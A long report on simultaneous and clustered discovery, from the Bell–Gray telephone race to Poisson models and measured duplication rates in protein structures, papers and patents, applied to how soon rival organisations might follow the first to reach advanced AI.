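# Simultaneous and clustered discovery, and what it implies for when several organisations reach advanced AI

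## What clustered discovery means and why it matters to AI forecasts

Multiple discovery, also known as simultaneous invention, occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery. Observers of science have remarked on it for about two centuries, and many concluded that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it, and quite possibly several people will. A new technique also often leads to a run of different discoveries soon afterwards. Both patterns bear on how soon other organisations would follow the first one to build a very advanced AI system.

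The telephone is the familiar example. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device that sends speech along a wire by varying the electrical resistance of a transmitter. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf and amateur inventor, applied for a patent. A few hours later Elisha Gray, a professional inventor with several electrical patents, filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still to be developed.

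*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) recounts how Bell and Gray both arrived at the telephone while trying to improve the telegraph. Until 1872 an American telegraph wire could carry only one message at a time. That year Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, adopted a system that carried two, and it was obvious that a system for carrying many would make its inventor rich. Bell read about the new system in a Boston newspaper and began work on a better one. He started from apparatus by the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, in which a vibrating tuning fork interrupted a current at the frequency of an audible tone. Gray came to the problem in early 1874, when his nephew was at a zinc bathtub, giving himself small shocks from a battery circuit with a vibrating reed in it. Gray noticed that a hand rubbing the tub reproduced the hum of the reed. Both men ended up trying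 to send many tones down one wire, which is close to sending a voice.

The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people or groups make without learning it from one another. A singleton is a discovery made by only one person or group. Imitation means reaching a result after learning how someone else did it or studying their product. If Gray had read Bell's patent application and built a telephone from it, that would have been imitation, however quickly he did it.

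The discoveries that make up a multiple need not be close together in time. Merton included cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats what somebody else found years before. For example, many of the English scientist Henry Cavendish's results stayed unknown after his death, and others made the same discoveries again. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes this example from an earlier paper of Merton's, where he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the "residual cases" in need of explanation. Even if he was right, the second discoverer could still arrive decades after the first.

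### Three patterns that look alike

Discoveries can cluster because several groups independently make the same discovery, because one technique makes several different discoveries possible, or because followers copy a leader. These causes look much the same on a timeline, but they have quite different implications for how long others take to catch up with a leader.

Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 show how one technique can lead to different inventions. Within weeks of the bathtub episode, he had seen three uses for what he called vibratory currents: a "musical telegraph" (in effect an electric organ), a telegraph that gave each message its own tone, and a way to transmit the human voice. None of these inventions duplicated another, so they are not evidence that inventors tend to duplicate each other's work.

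The first step is to compare the results. If they differ but rest on the same recent technique, the cluster is a series of separate discoveries. If they are the same, the explanation depends on what the later group knew and when. Dated notebooks and letters may show that the later group had taken the decisive step before the earlier one disclosed anything, which rules out copying. Copying also cannot be the whole explanation if groups with no access to the leader's work made the same discovery. When many groups are involved, discoveries that cluster after a new instrument goes on sale, some of them before the leader's announcement, suggest independent work, while imitation is more likely if they all follow the announcement and come only from people who could read it.

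Small design choices are also evidence of whether one inventor copied another, since a copyist tends to reproduce arbitrary details along with useful ones. Gray's and Bell's telephone designs both moved a needle in a bath of liquid. In Gray's, the electrical resistance changed with the distance between the needle's tip and an electrode at the bottom of the bath. In Bell's, it changed with how much of a wedge-shaped needle was under the surface. This difference fits independent invention, although a careful copyist could have altered the details.

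Lawyers for rival telephone companies raised the question of copying at great length. They alleged that Bell's application, as filed, had contained no liquid transmitter, and that his solicitors learned about Gray's by dishonest means within four days. The Bell company's reply appears in U.S. Reports, the official record of Supreme Court cases. The accusation never succeeded in court. One reason to doubt it, given in the Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Graham Bell*, is that Bell had been working with various transmitters for years, including liquid ones. Hounshell is a little more cautious, noting that some question remains about how and when the paragraph on liquid resistance got into Bell's final specification.

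Even if neither man copied the other, Bell and Gray knew of each other's work. Bell heard about Gray's experiments in late spring 1874 and immediately began working faster. By the following year, each suspected the other of spying. Knowing that a rival is pursuing something, or has succeeded at it, is different from knowing how the rival does it. Imitation, as the term is used here, requires knowing how. But knowing only that a rival is trying or has succeeded can still shorten the time a competitor takes, and that is much harder to keep secret than the method.

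### Shared causes and private delays

A shared cause makes a result possible for many organisations at once. In research, it might be a published method, cheaper hardware or a new instrument. A private delay is the time that one organisation needs to reach the result after the shared causes are in place. Suppose that snow has closed the only road out of a village, and nobody knows whether the plough will come tonight or on Thursday. The plough is the shared cause, and the time each household then needs to dig out its own car is a private delay.

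How far apart the villagers arrive in town has nothing to do with when the plough comes. It depends on the digging. If every car is under a similar amount of snow, they will all arrive within the hour, even if they had to wait three days for the road to open. If one household has a good shovel and its neighbour has none, the gap may be most of a day. In the same way, a forecaster can be very unsure when advanced AI will arrive and still have a fairly definite view about the gap between the first organisation and the second. (The neighbour might also borrow the shovel, or walk out along the path that the first household has cleared. That is where imitation comes in.)

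For the telephone, the shared causes were the state of telegraphy and the reward on offer for a better telegraph. The private delays differed greatly in kind. Bell had almost no mechanical skill, and at first he could not get his Helmholtz interrupter to run for more than a few seconds. His apparatus improved only after October 1874, when a backer, Gardiner Hubbard, paid for an electrical expert and the services of an instrument maker. Gray had no such trouble, and on 1 January 1875 he concluded that some simple device could transmit the voice. Bell's own work did not convince him that speech could be sent at all until that summer. But Gray thought that a multiplex telegraph, which carried many messages at once, would pay much better, so he put the voice aside. In October 1875 he told his patent attorney that the "talking telegraph" had no commercial value at present. Later that month he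 saw two boys playing with a tin-can telephone and realised at once how to build an electric one, but he still waited more than three months before taking any step to protect the idea.

Gray would have been months ahead of Bell if he had filed promptly in October, and he might not have filed at all if he had stayed entirely absorbed in telegraphy. Shared causes can explain why two men were able to invent the telephone within the same couple of years. But the papers arrived on the same day by luck, so the few hours between the filings are a poor guide to how long a second inventor usually takes. A private delay is also partly a matter of choice, since Gray was slow because he misjudged what the invention was worth.

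Merton pointed out that the record of a multiple usually names the people who solved the problem but leaves out how many others worked on it without success. Nobody really knows how many researchers, of what competence, must work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. He argued that if the number falls far enough, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. So when only four or five organisations can afford to pursue a technology seriously, a long history of multiples among thousands of scientists does not guarantee that a second organisation will succeed soon after the first.

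### The forecasting question

If one organisation reaches a defined level of advanced AI, how long will it be before a second does, and then a third? This question is separate from the more familiar dispute about when the first organisation will reach that level.

In this report, the frontier is the best AI capability that any developer has shown by a given date. A follower's lag is the time between the first organisation reaching a capability and that follower reaching it. The lead is how far the first organisation is ahead of the second, in calendar time unless otherwise stated. If one developer crosses a threshold in March, another in September and a third the following March, the first has a lead of six months, and the followers have lags of six and twelve months.

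The forecast counts followers whether they reach advanced AI by their own work, by imitation or by a mixture of the two. Evidence about multiples is most useful when the leader keeps its methods secret, because it suggests how soon others would arrive without the leader's help. Imitation would usually shorten the lag. A follower may also give up. When Gray learned that Bell's application had come in ahead of his caveat, his attorney told him that he could still contest it by filing his own application, but advised against it. Gray's financial backer wanted him to stick to telegraphy, and Gray dropped the matter.

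None of this can be measured without a stated threshold for "advanced AI". In the case of the telephone, different thresholds give different answers about who was first and by how much. If the threshold is reproducing musical tones, Johann Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster, had a device that did so in 1861. If it is a written description of a workable way to send speech, Bell and Gray reached it within hours of each other on 14 February 1876. If it is intelligible speech from a working instrument, Bell reached it on 10 March, by which time Gray was no longer trying. Commercial telephones followed in 1877. The choice of threshold also had legal consequences. In *Dolbear v. Am. Bell Tel. Co.* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Bell had never transmitted clearly understandable words when he applied for his patent, but upheld it because he had described the process well enough for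 a skilled mechanic to make it work.

The people with the most at stake may also choose the threshold. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) describes a quarrel between Bell and his own lawyer, Chauncey Smith, just before the first telephone trial in 1879. Bell wanted to rest the case on his method of producing a continuously varying current. Smith preferred the claim that covered the transmission of speech, and he got his way. The other side had prepared for the wrong argument, coming to court ready to prove that the varying current was already known. American courts later gave Bell a monopoly over every form of telephone, based on a reading of his patent that Britain's leading electrical journal called "preposterous".

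"Advanced AI" is vaguer than "telephone", so two people could agree about every fact and still disagree by years about when a second organisation had reached it. A usable threshold has to specify the tasks, the standard of performance, the amount of human help allowed, and whether a private demonstration counts or only a public release. Gray had a workable design for months before anybody at the Patent Office knew of it. A developer could likewise have a system for months before outsiders hear about it, so the time between two releases may be a misleading guide to the time between the completion of the two systems.

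A lead can be measured in calendar time, ideas or capability, and the three measures can give different results. A lead in ideas consists of the useful methods that the leader knows and the follower does not. A lead in capability is the difference between what their best systems can do on the same day. For several months in 1875 Gray had a lead in ideas over Bell, because he already believed a simple device could carry the voice, but he still lost. A lead in ideas can also disappear overnight if somebody publishes or leaks the method, though the follower may still need months to build a working system from it. If progress speeds up, a constant lead of six months becomes a growing lead in capability, because more happens in each six months. One observer may then be right that the leader is pulling away, and another may be right that the gap in time has not changed.

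If one organisation reaches advanced AI years before the next, it might be able to turn its lead into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. That is much harder to imagine with a lead of only weeks, though how much harder depends on what the system can do in that time.

The lag also limits how long a leader can take precautions before others catch up. A developer with a twelve-month lead could spend six months testing a system and fixing the problems it finds and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken if it did the same, by competitors who might not be testing at all. To use its lead this way, a developer needs a rough idea of how long the lead is. If it overestimates, it could be overtaken while still testing.

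Clustering also affects who has to take part if developers or governments want to agree on limits. An agreement between the first two organisations to reach advanced AI may hold for a while if the third is five years away. But if three more are likely to get there within the year, it won't limit what they do. Negotiators would have to include them before they reach advanced AI, when it may not yet be clear which organisations they are.

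## Historical lists of simultaneous discoveries and the models fitted to them

In 1922 the American sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a short paper with a list of nearly 150 multiples. They compiled it from histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention, recording the claimants' names and the dates. The list includes sunspots, logarithms, the calculus, oxygen and the telephone.

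Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs mental ability and a stock of existing knowledge and tools. In a large population the supply of ability hardly changes from one generation to the next, so if inventions suddenly become more frequent, the cause is probably a change in the stock of knowledge and tools. They thought that once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was going to build a steamboat. They accepted that this took talent but denied that it depended on any particular talented person. Storer, introducing a volume of Merton's papers, credits Ogburn's work of this period with basic ideas about how science and technology evolve.

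Forty years later, Merton complained that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all kept noticing multiples, but hardly anybody had studied them systematically. His own attempt was *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), for which he and his collaborator Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples. The cases run from 1600 to 1950, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). There were two discoverers in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, five in 6, and six or more in 11. Merton also found that the discoveries were a year or less apart in about a fifth of the cases and ten years or more apart in about a third.

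Merton's claim that every discovery is in principle a multiple went further than Ogburn and Thomas's conclusion.

### Singletons as interrupted multiples

Most discoveries in any textbook nonetheless have one name attached to them. Merton's explanation was that many singletons are multiples that were cut short. If two laboratories are within a few months of the same result and the first one publishes, the second may read the paper and drop the project. The historical record then contains a singleton, although a second discovery was on its way.

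The direct evidence includes scientists who said in print that they had abandoned a line of work because somebody else had finished it. Merton also argued from how scientists behave. In Brooke's summary, their concern for priority suggests that they know others are close behind. Merton cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry more often than any other motive for their work except curiosity. He also quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who were already complaining in the late 1820s that men of science had to work in haste and isolation for fear that a competitor would get there first.

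It is a good argument that there were more multiples than the records show, but it doesn't show that every singleton had a second discoverer on the way. People may hurry because they fear a rival who doesn't exist or who will fail. They are also most likely to hurry in crowded fields, and how scientists behave there is weak evidence about uncrowded ones.

Merton's hypothesis is also difficult to test. A duplicate discovery counts in its favour, but the absence of one may mean only that news of the first discovery spread before anyone else could make it independently. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Testing it would require predicting what fraction of discoveries should be multiples under given conditions, and then counting how many are.

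### What the lists leave out

Neither list can supply that fraction, because neither includes the total number of discoveries. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) notes that the number of examples suggests multiple invention can't be particularly rare, but doesn't tell us the rate. Merton's 264 multiples would be 44% of a pool of 600 discoveries, but only about 0.26% of a pool of 100,000. Merton could fairly reply that a simple count of singletons would mislead too, since some of them are interrupted multiples, but then the number of interrupted multiples is unknown as well as the total number of discoveries.

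The cases are also not a random sample. Ogburn and Thomas worked from histories, which mostly describe important discoveries, and disputes over priority leave letters and pamphlets that make duplicated discoveries easier for historians to find. Important problems attract more people, so their solutions are probably duplicated more often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate and concludes that duplication is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for others. This bias may matter less for a forecast about advanced AI, because everyone involved already knows that the payoff would be large. The famous cases could therefore be the fairer comparison, except that many come from fields where people needed little more than a desk and a library to take part.

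The lists miss multiples as well as singletons. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury trace one model through the twentieth century. The statistician Udny Yule devised it in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species and most contain only one or two. The economist Herbert Simon later arrived at essentially the same model to explain why a few words are very common, and in 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert did so again, calling it "preferential attachment". Simkin and Roychowdhury also count at least six rediscoveries of the branching process, a related piece of mathematics from the middle of the nineteenth century. Nobody compiling a list in 1922 or 1961 could have included most of these cases, because either the duplicate did not exist yet or nobody had noticed that two papers in different fields contained the same equations.

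A harder objection concerns what counts as the same discovery. The standard example is the conservation of energy, which histories often credit to at least four people in the 1840s. Robert Mayer, a German physician, reasoned towards it from the heat of the human body. James Joule, an English brewer, measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Ludwig Colding, a Danish engineer, experimented on friction. Hermann von Helmholtz gave the idea a general mathematical form. These look like one discovery only when such details are left out. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that what we see is "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but the rapid and disorderly appearance of the elements from which others soon put the theory together.

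One reply is to describe discoveries more finely and see whether any multiples survive, and in mathematics some do. Whitty suggests looking at individual theorems, where it is much easier to tell whether two people found the same thing. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up when one adds powers of whole numbers, appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. It is hard to attribute this match to loose description, and historians who have looked for contact between the two men think they worked independently. Kepler classified a family of regular tilings of the plane in 1619, and a Scottish mathematician classified them again in 1905, as did an Italian entomologist in 1907.

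Even with theorems, people can disagree about whether two results are the same discovery. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a certain logic problem is at least as hard as any problem in a very large class. Leonid Levin found a similar result in Moscow at about the same time, but Whitty calls it only "roughly equivalent".

A second reply is that a loose description is sometimes the right one. Someone who wants to know when a second company will have a working telephone doesn't much care whether its transmitter uses a needle in liquid or a metal diaphragm. Similarly, a second organisation could reach advanced AI by a rather different method and have much the same effect on the world. But anyone who uses a loose description has to apply it to the whole list, and the looser it is, the more discoveries will count as multiples.

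### The Poisson model

If nobody has counted the singletons, it might still be possible to estimate their number by taking a simple model of how discoveries happen, fitting it to the multiples, and calculating how many singletons it implies.

Suppose that $N$ people work on a problem. Each has a small chance $p$ of solving it in a given period, and nobody's success or failure affects anybody else's. The chance that one person fails is $1-p$, so the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^N$. For exactly $k$ people to succeed, some particular group of $k$ has to succeed while the other $N-k$ fail. The probability of that is $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$, and there are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible groups, so

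$$P(k)=\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

When $N$ is large and $p$ is small, only their product matters. A thousand people with one chance in a thousand each will give practically the same answer as ten thousand people with one chance in ten thousand. Call this product $m$. It is the average number of people who solve a problem, and the formula above becomes

$$P(k)\approx\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!},$$

which is the Poisson distribution with mean $m$.

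If $m=1$, an average of one person solves each problem. The chance that nobody solves a given problem is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and the chance that exactly one person does is also 37%. That leaves 26% for two or more. Only the 63% of problems that somebody solved can appear in the historical record, so 26 out of 63, or about 42%, of recorded discoveries would be multiples.

The share of multiples among the discoveries that somebody made depends heavily on the mean, $m$. It is about 5% when $m$ is 0.1 and 84% when $m$ is 3.

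The searchers needn't be equally good, either. If their chances differ but are all small, $m$ is the sum of the chances. This fits quite well with Merton's view of genius. He thought that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. In the model, one person with a 5% chance adds as much to $m$ as fifty people with a 0.1% chance each.

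Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, illustrated the model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach into a tree of a thousand apples and grab one at random. Some apples will be grabbed by one man, some by several and many by none. With one man per apple on average, $m$ is 1, and the model predicts that 184 apples will be grabbed by two men, 61 by three and 15 by four. Merton's list had 179 multiples with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four.

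Price's predictions are very close to Merton's counts. The model also gives the right total, 264 multiples from a thousand apples, but this isn't evidence for it, because Price could have chosen any number of apples. The pattern across pairs, triples and quadruples is better evidence. The model fits badly at the high end, where it predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers and Merton counted eleven.

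The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took the idea further in the late 1970s by fitting Poisson distributions to the older lists and then to 579 multiples he had collected himself. In his own list, 449 multiples had two discoverers, 104 had three and 18 had four. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8 gives 435, 116 and 23. With that mean, 45% of the possible discoveries are not made in the period, and about 35% of those that are made are multiples. Simonton's list grew to 1,434 cases, and Li and colleagues argue that both his counts and Merton's include more discoveries made many times than a Poisson distribution would predict.

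Simonton used the fits to argue against the view that multiples show the power of the zeitgeist, the intellectual climate of the time. He reasoned that if that climate made each discovery nearly certain, the mean should be high and most discoveries should have many discoverers. With a mean of 5, fewer than one multiple in ten would be a pair, but pairs are the clear majority in both his list and Merton's. He concluded that each discovery depends a good deal on chance.

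### When some problems attract more people

The simple Poisson model gives every problem the same mean, but real problems differ enormously in how many people work on them and how many of those people could succeed. Whitty gives an example from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. In 1977 two sets of mathematicians independently made the same conjecture about colouring a type of network. Whitty finds this unsurprising, because colouring problems were fashionable and anybody at the cutting edge might have thought of it. Tom Fowler proved the conjecture in his 1998 doctoral thesis, using elaborate methods that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks the chances of a second proof that year were very remote, which implies a much lower mean for the proof than for the conjecture.

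Uneven interest raises the share of multiples. Suppose that four fifths of problems have a mean of 0.25 solvers and the remaining fifth have a mean of 4, so the average over all problems is still 1. Then nobody solves 63% of the problems, exactly one person solves 17%, and two or more people solve 20%. Of the discoveries that somebody makes, 54% are multiples, compared with 42% when interest was even. The share is higher because the crowded problems are usually solved more than once, while most of the others are never solved.

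Statisticians usually let the mean vary smoothly. A common choice is to draw each problem's mean from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a "shape" parameter that controls how uneven the means are. A low shape value makes them very uneven. With an average of $m$ and a shape of $s$, the chances that nobody solves a problem and that exactly one person does are

$$P(0)=\left(1+\frac{m}{s}\right)^{-s},\qquad P(1)=m\left(1+\frac{m}{s}\right)^{-(s+1)}.$$

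With an average of 1 and a shape of 0.25, about 44% of problems have a mean below 0.1 and about 7% have a mean above 4. The formulas give $5^{-0.25}$, or 67%, for problems that nobody solves, and $5^{-1.25}$, or 13%, for problems that one person solves. Two or more people solve the remaining 20%, so about 60% of solved problems are multiples.

Researchers in this model don't talk to each other, copy each other, or join a field because a rival has succeeded there. Uneven interest is enough to raise the share of multiples from 42% to 60% and to produce some discoveries with a great many discoverers. But the counts could follow exactly the same curve if each discovery of a result made another discovery of it more likely, for example by drawing people to the problem. So a good match to this curve can't show which process was at work.

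Allowing for uneven interest raises the estimated share of multiples if the average number of discoverers stays the same. But a historian doesn't know that average, and working backwards from a list of multiples can give a lower share instead. The table compares Merton's counts with two models that each give a total of 264 multiples. The second model is an illustration with round numbers, and has a much larger pool of much less popular problems.

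| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Even interest: 1,000 problems, mean 1 | Uneven interest: 13,000 problems, mean 0.1, shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 | about 12,100 |
| One | unknown | 368 | 606 |
| Two | 179 | 184 | 167 |
| Three | 51 | 61 | 58 |
| Four | 17 | 15 | 23 |
| Five | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Six or more | 11 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Multiples as a share of discoveries made | unknown | 42% | 30% |

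Neither model matches perfectly. The first does better on pairs and quadruples, and the second does much better on discoveries with six or more discoverers. Yet they disagree about the number of singletons by more than half, and about the number of unsolved problems by a factor of more than thirty. The trouble is that the two rows that would settle the matter are the ones nobody has observed. (The earlier example, with a mean of 1 and a shape of 0.25, would not suit Merton's list at all. Only a third of its multiples are pairs, while two thirds of Merton's are.)

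The models therefore leave the denominator unmeasured. They estimate the number of singletons by assuming how interest is spread across problems, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

### What a good fit can prove

Even a perfect Poisson fit would not show that discovery is purely a matter of chance. The number of road accidents in a city on winter mornings may follow a Poisson distribution very well even though ice raises the mean. Similarly, a new instrument or published method can raise $m$ for everybody working on a problem, while luck decides which of them succeed. Ogburn and Thomas wrote mostly about what sets the mean and Simonton mostly about the scatter around it, so both could be right.

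A good fit would not show that discoveries are inevitable either. With a mean of 1, 37% of the possible discoveries go unmade in the period. If people keep searching at the same rate for a second period, the mean doubles and the unmade share falls to 14%. After five periods it is below 1%. A discovery can therefore be nearly certain within a century and still be quite likely not to happen in a given decade, so "inevitable" is too vague unless the period is stated.

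The simple model also leaves out the interruption that Merton's argument depended on. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner centred two 1983 papers on it, *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* and *Multiple Discoveries in Science*. They proposed that communication limits the number of multiples, because people stop looking for a result once they hear that someone has found it. Each discovery therefore makes another of the same thing less likely, which statisticians call negative contagion. A model that includes this effect can fit the historical counts at least as closely as the plain Poisson does.

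Brannigan and Wanner also tested the theory against changes over time. If communication ends a run of duplicate discoveries, better journals and faster post should leave less time for duplicates. The gap between the first discoverer and the last should shrink, and discoveries with many discoverers should become rarer. They reported both changes in the historical record. This supports the theory, but part of the trend may come from the date at which a list ends. In a list that ends in 1950, a discovery from 1650 has had three hundred years to be repeated, while one from 1940 has had only ten, so recent gaps would look short even if communication had not improved.

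*Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (Simonton, 1986) examined the Brannigan–Wanner model. Communication between researchers removes discoveries with very many discoverers, while uneven interest in problems adds them. These effects can partly cancel out, so the counts may look like a simple Poisson distribution even when rivals communicate and interest is uneven. Counts alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Simulations that add communication, or let the supply of problems run out, leave the distribution of multiples much the same and mainly change the number of problems that nobody solves.

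The Poisson formula assumes many searchers, each with a small chance of success. This is its most doubtful assumption when the question is how soon a second organisation would follow the first to advanced AI. Suppose instead that five organisations are trying and that each has an 80% chance of succeeding within ten years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least two succeed is more than 99%. But organisations that use the same methods are unlikely to be independent. If there is a 20% chance that their shared approach fails for all five, and an 80% chance that it works for all five, the probability of at least two successes is only 80%, even though each organisation's chance is unchanged. A first success would then be very strong evidence that the others would succeed too.

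## How often papers and patents duplicate each other

Measuring how common multiples are requires counting singletons too. A few researchers have done this for a single field, database or patent office. Clancy reviews a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom (1974), a text analysis by Painter and colleagues (2020), a search of the medical literature by Bikard (2020) and a study of patent disputes by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020). The most careful count is in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2025), which uses an archive of protein structures. The highest rate in these five studies is more than two hundred times the lowest.

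| Study | What the researchers searched | What they counted as a duplicate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Answers from 1,947 scientists | Somebody has already published the result of the scientist's current project | 1.2% of scientists |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 structures of proteins and similar molecules, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish the same or a very similar structure before either makes it public | Just under 5% of structures |
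| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the same word in the same year | 197 words, or 5.6% |
| Bikard | 29.3 million biomedical papers | Later papers keep citing two papers side by side | 10,927 pairs, or about 0.04% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million successful US patent applications | The Patent Office rules on which of two rivals invented first | 1,329 rulings, or about 0.02% |

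### What each study counts

Hagstrom surveyed mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966, and 63% said that somebody had anticipated their work at least once in their careers. The 1.2% in the table comes from a narrower question about their current projects. Clancy assumes that these scientists were halfway through their projects on average, which puts the risk over a whole project at about 2.5%. The two answers are fairly consistent, since a scientist with a 2.5% risk per project would have a 63% chance of being anticipated at least once in about 39 projects. But the scientists decided for themselves what counted as the same work. The 1.2% may also be too low, because some of those who had been anticipated had presumably dropped that project already and were answering about the next one.

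Hill and Stein used archive records, rather than people's memories, to find teams that had solved the same protein structure. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by firing x-rays at crystals of them. Journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, which keeps it secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If a second team uploads a structure of the same protein during those months, it cannot have copied the first team's structure from the archive or the published paper. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such cases, involving 3,279 structures.

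In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a pair of linked proteins in February 2012, and a team at the University of California, Irvine, collected its own in September. Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden on 3 April. Irvine's structure became public in June, with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's in August. Leiden learned of the other paper while its own was under review, and reported that the two teams had found essentially the same arrangement. Irvine had collected its data seven months after Leiden and uploaded its structure only a week before, but the publication dates alone would suggest that it was two months ahead.

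The count of just under 5% covers only races in which both teams had finished. Biologists usually upload a structure one to two years after collecting the data, and if a rival publishes during that time, the case doesn't count. Hill and Stein also left out near ties, including pairs of papers that an editor had published together in the same issue, because they wanted races with a clear winner. Near ties are very clear examples of multiples, so leaving them out makes the rate too low. However, Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences are at least 50% alike, a fairly loose standard that raises the rate. Clancy gives a lower figure, 2.9% of proteins, from a 2020 version of the study. Part of the difference may come from counting proteins rather than structures, because a race between two teams involves one protein but two structures.

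Painter and colleagues listed the technical words that papers in evolutionary medicine used between 1991 and 2006, then looked for new ones that later papers took up. A new word usually meant that somebody had borrowed a concept from another field. Two papers that introduced the same word in the same year could have had the same author, so Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2–3%. Even that may be too high, since two groups can borrow the same concept and use it quite differently.

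Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together inside one pair of brackets, reasoning that those authors think the two papers found the same thing. The pairs he identified do look like multiples, with similar wording and close dates, and journals often printed them back to back. But a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Clancy couldn't tell how many of the 29.3 million papers could have qualified. If a tenth could, the rate of multiples among them would be about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred could, it would be 3.7%. Hill and Stein add that the method misses losing teams that never published or were rarely cited.

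Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected every decision from 1998 to 2014. Clancy's 0.02% is too high in that it counts every decision as a true duplicate, although in 3.5% of them the office ruled that there had been no interference. However, it also leaves out duplicates that no examiner noticed and cases in which an applicant dropped out before a decision, as Gray did in 1876.

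Patents also have to differ from one another, so inventors have good reason to find another way of doing the same job. Two companies can sell competing telephones while holding patents that don't overlap. The 0.02% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a second company matches the first one's product. The protein races are better evidence on that question, because what matters there is whether the second team got the answer. But a protein has one right structure and nearly everybody uses the same method to find it, so it is easier than usual for two teams to reach the same result.

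### Important problems attract more rivals

All five rates are averages over many results that few people were waiting for. The structures in Hill and Stein's races averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. This suggests that teams race for the proteins that matter most, although a race might also bring a protein more attention.

Hill and Stein (2025) rule out that alternative in *Race to the Bottom*. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts available before work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. A structure at the 90th percentile of predicted citations was 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than one at the 10th, an increase of 60%. Clancy adds that the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.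 Highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's study were also more likely to say that somebody had anticipated them, and Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) found that examiners were more likely to cite a valuable patent when rejecting a later application as not new.

The effect is real but moderate. A rise of 4 percentage points that is also a rise of 60% implies a starting rate of about 7%, so even among the promising structures, only about one in ten was in a late-stage race, with a rival about to finish.

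Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would publish first between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure in the archive was about 3%. Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and those who worry about competition may have been more likely to answer. Still, a ninefold overestimate weakens Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about priority shows how close their rivals are.

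The anxiety affects research even when no rival exists. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster than the low-potential ones, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins rather than to publish first. In a survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive. An AI developer that overestimates how close its competitors are could cut its safety testing short for the same reason.

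Teams that lose a race usually continue the work. About 85% of those that lost after uploading a structure still published it, and their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners'. Teams that lost after collecting data but before uploading a structure took 1.4 years longer to get from one step to the other. They often widened the project and were more likely to use a technique that builds on an already published structure. Work that began independently thus became partly imitation, and a historian would find it hard to tell the two apart from the final papers alone.

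### If the first discoverer had given up

How long would the world have waited for a result if the first group to find it had given up? Clancy makes a rough estimate from the rates of simultaneous discovery. Suppose that the chance of somebody else finding the result is the same every year, and call it $h$. The probability that nobody finds it in twenty years is then

$$(1-h)^{20}.$$

This comes to 67% if $h$ is 2% and 54% if it is 3%. On these figures, if an ordinary paper had never been written, the odds would be slightly against anyone replacing it within two decades. Clancy suggests the yearly chance for an important idea might be more like 10%, which would lower the probability that nobody finds it within two decades to 12%.

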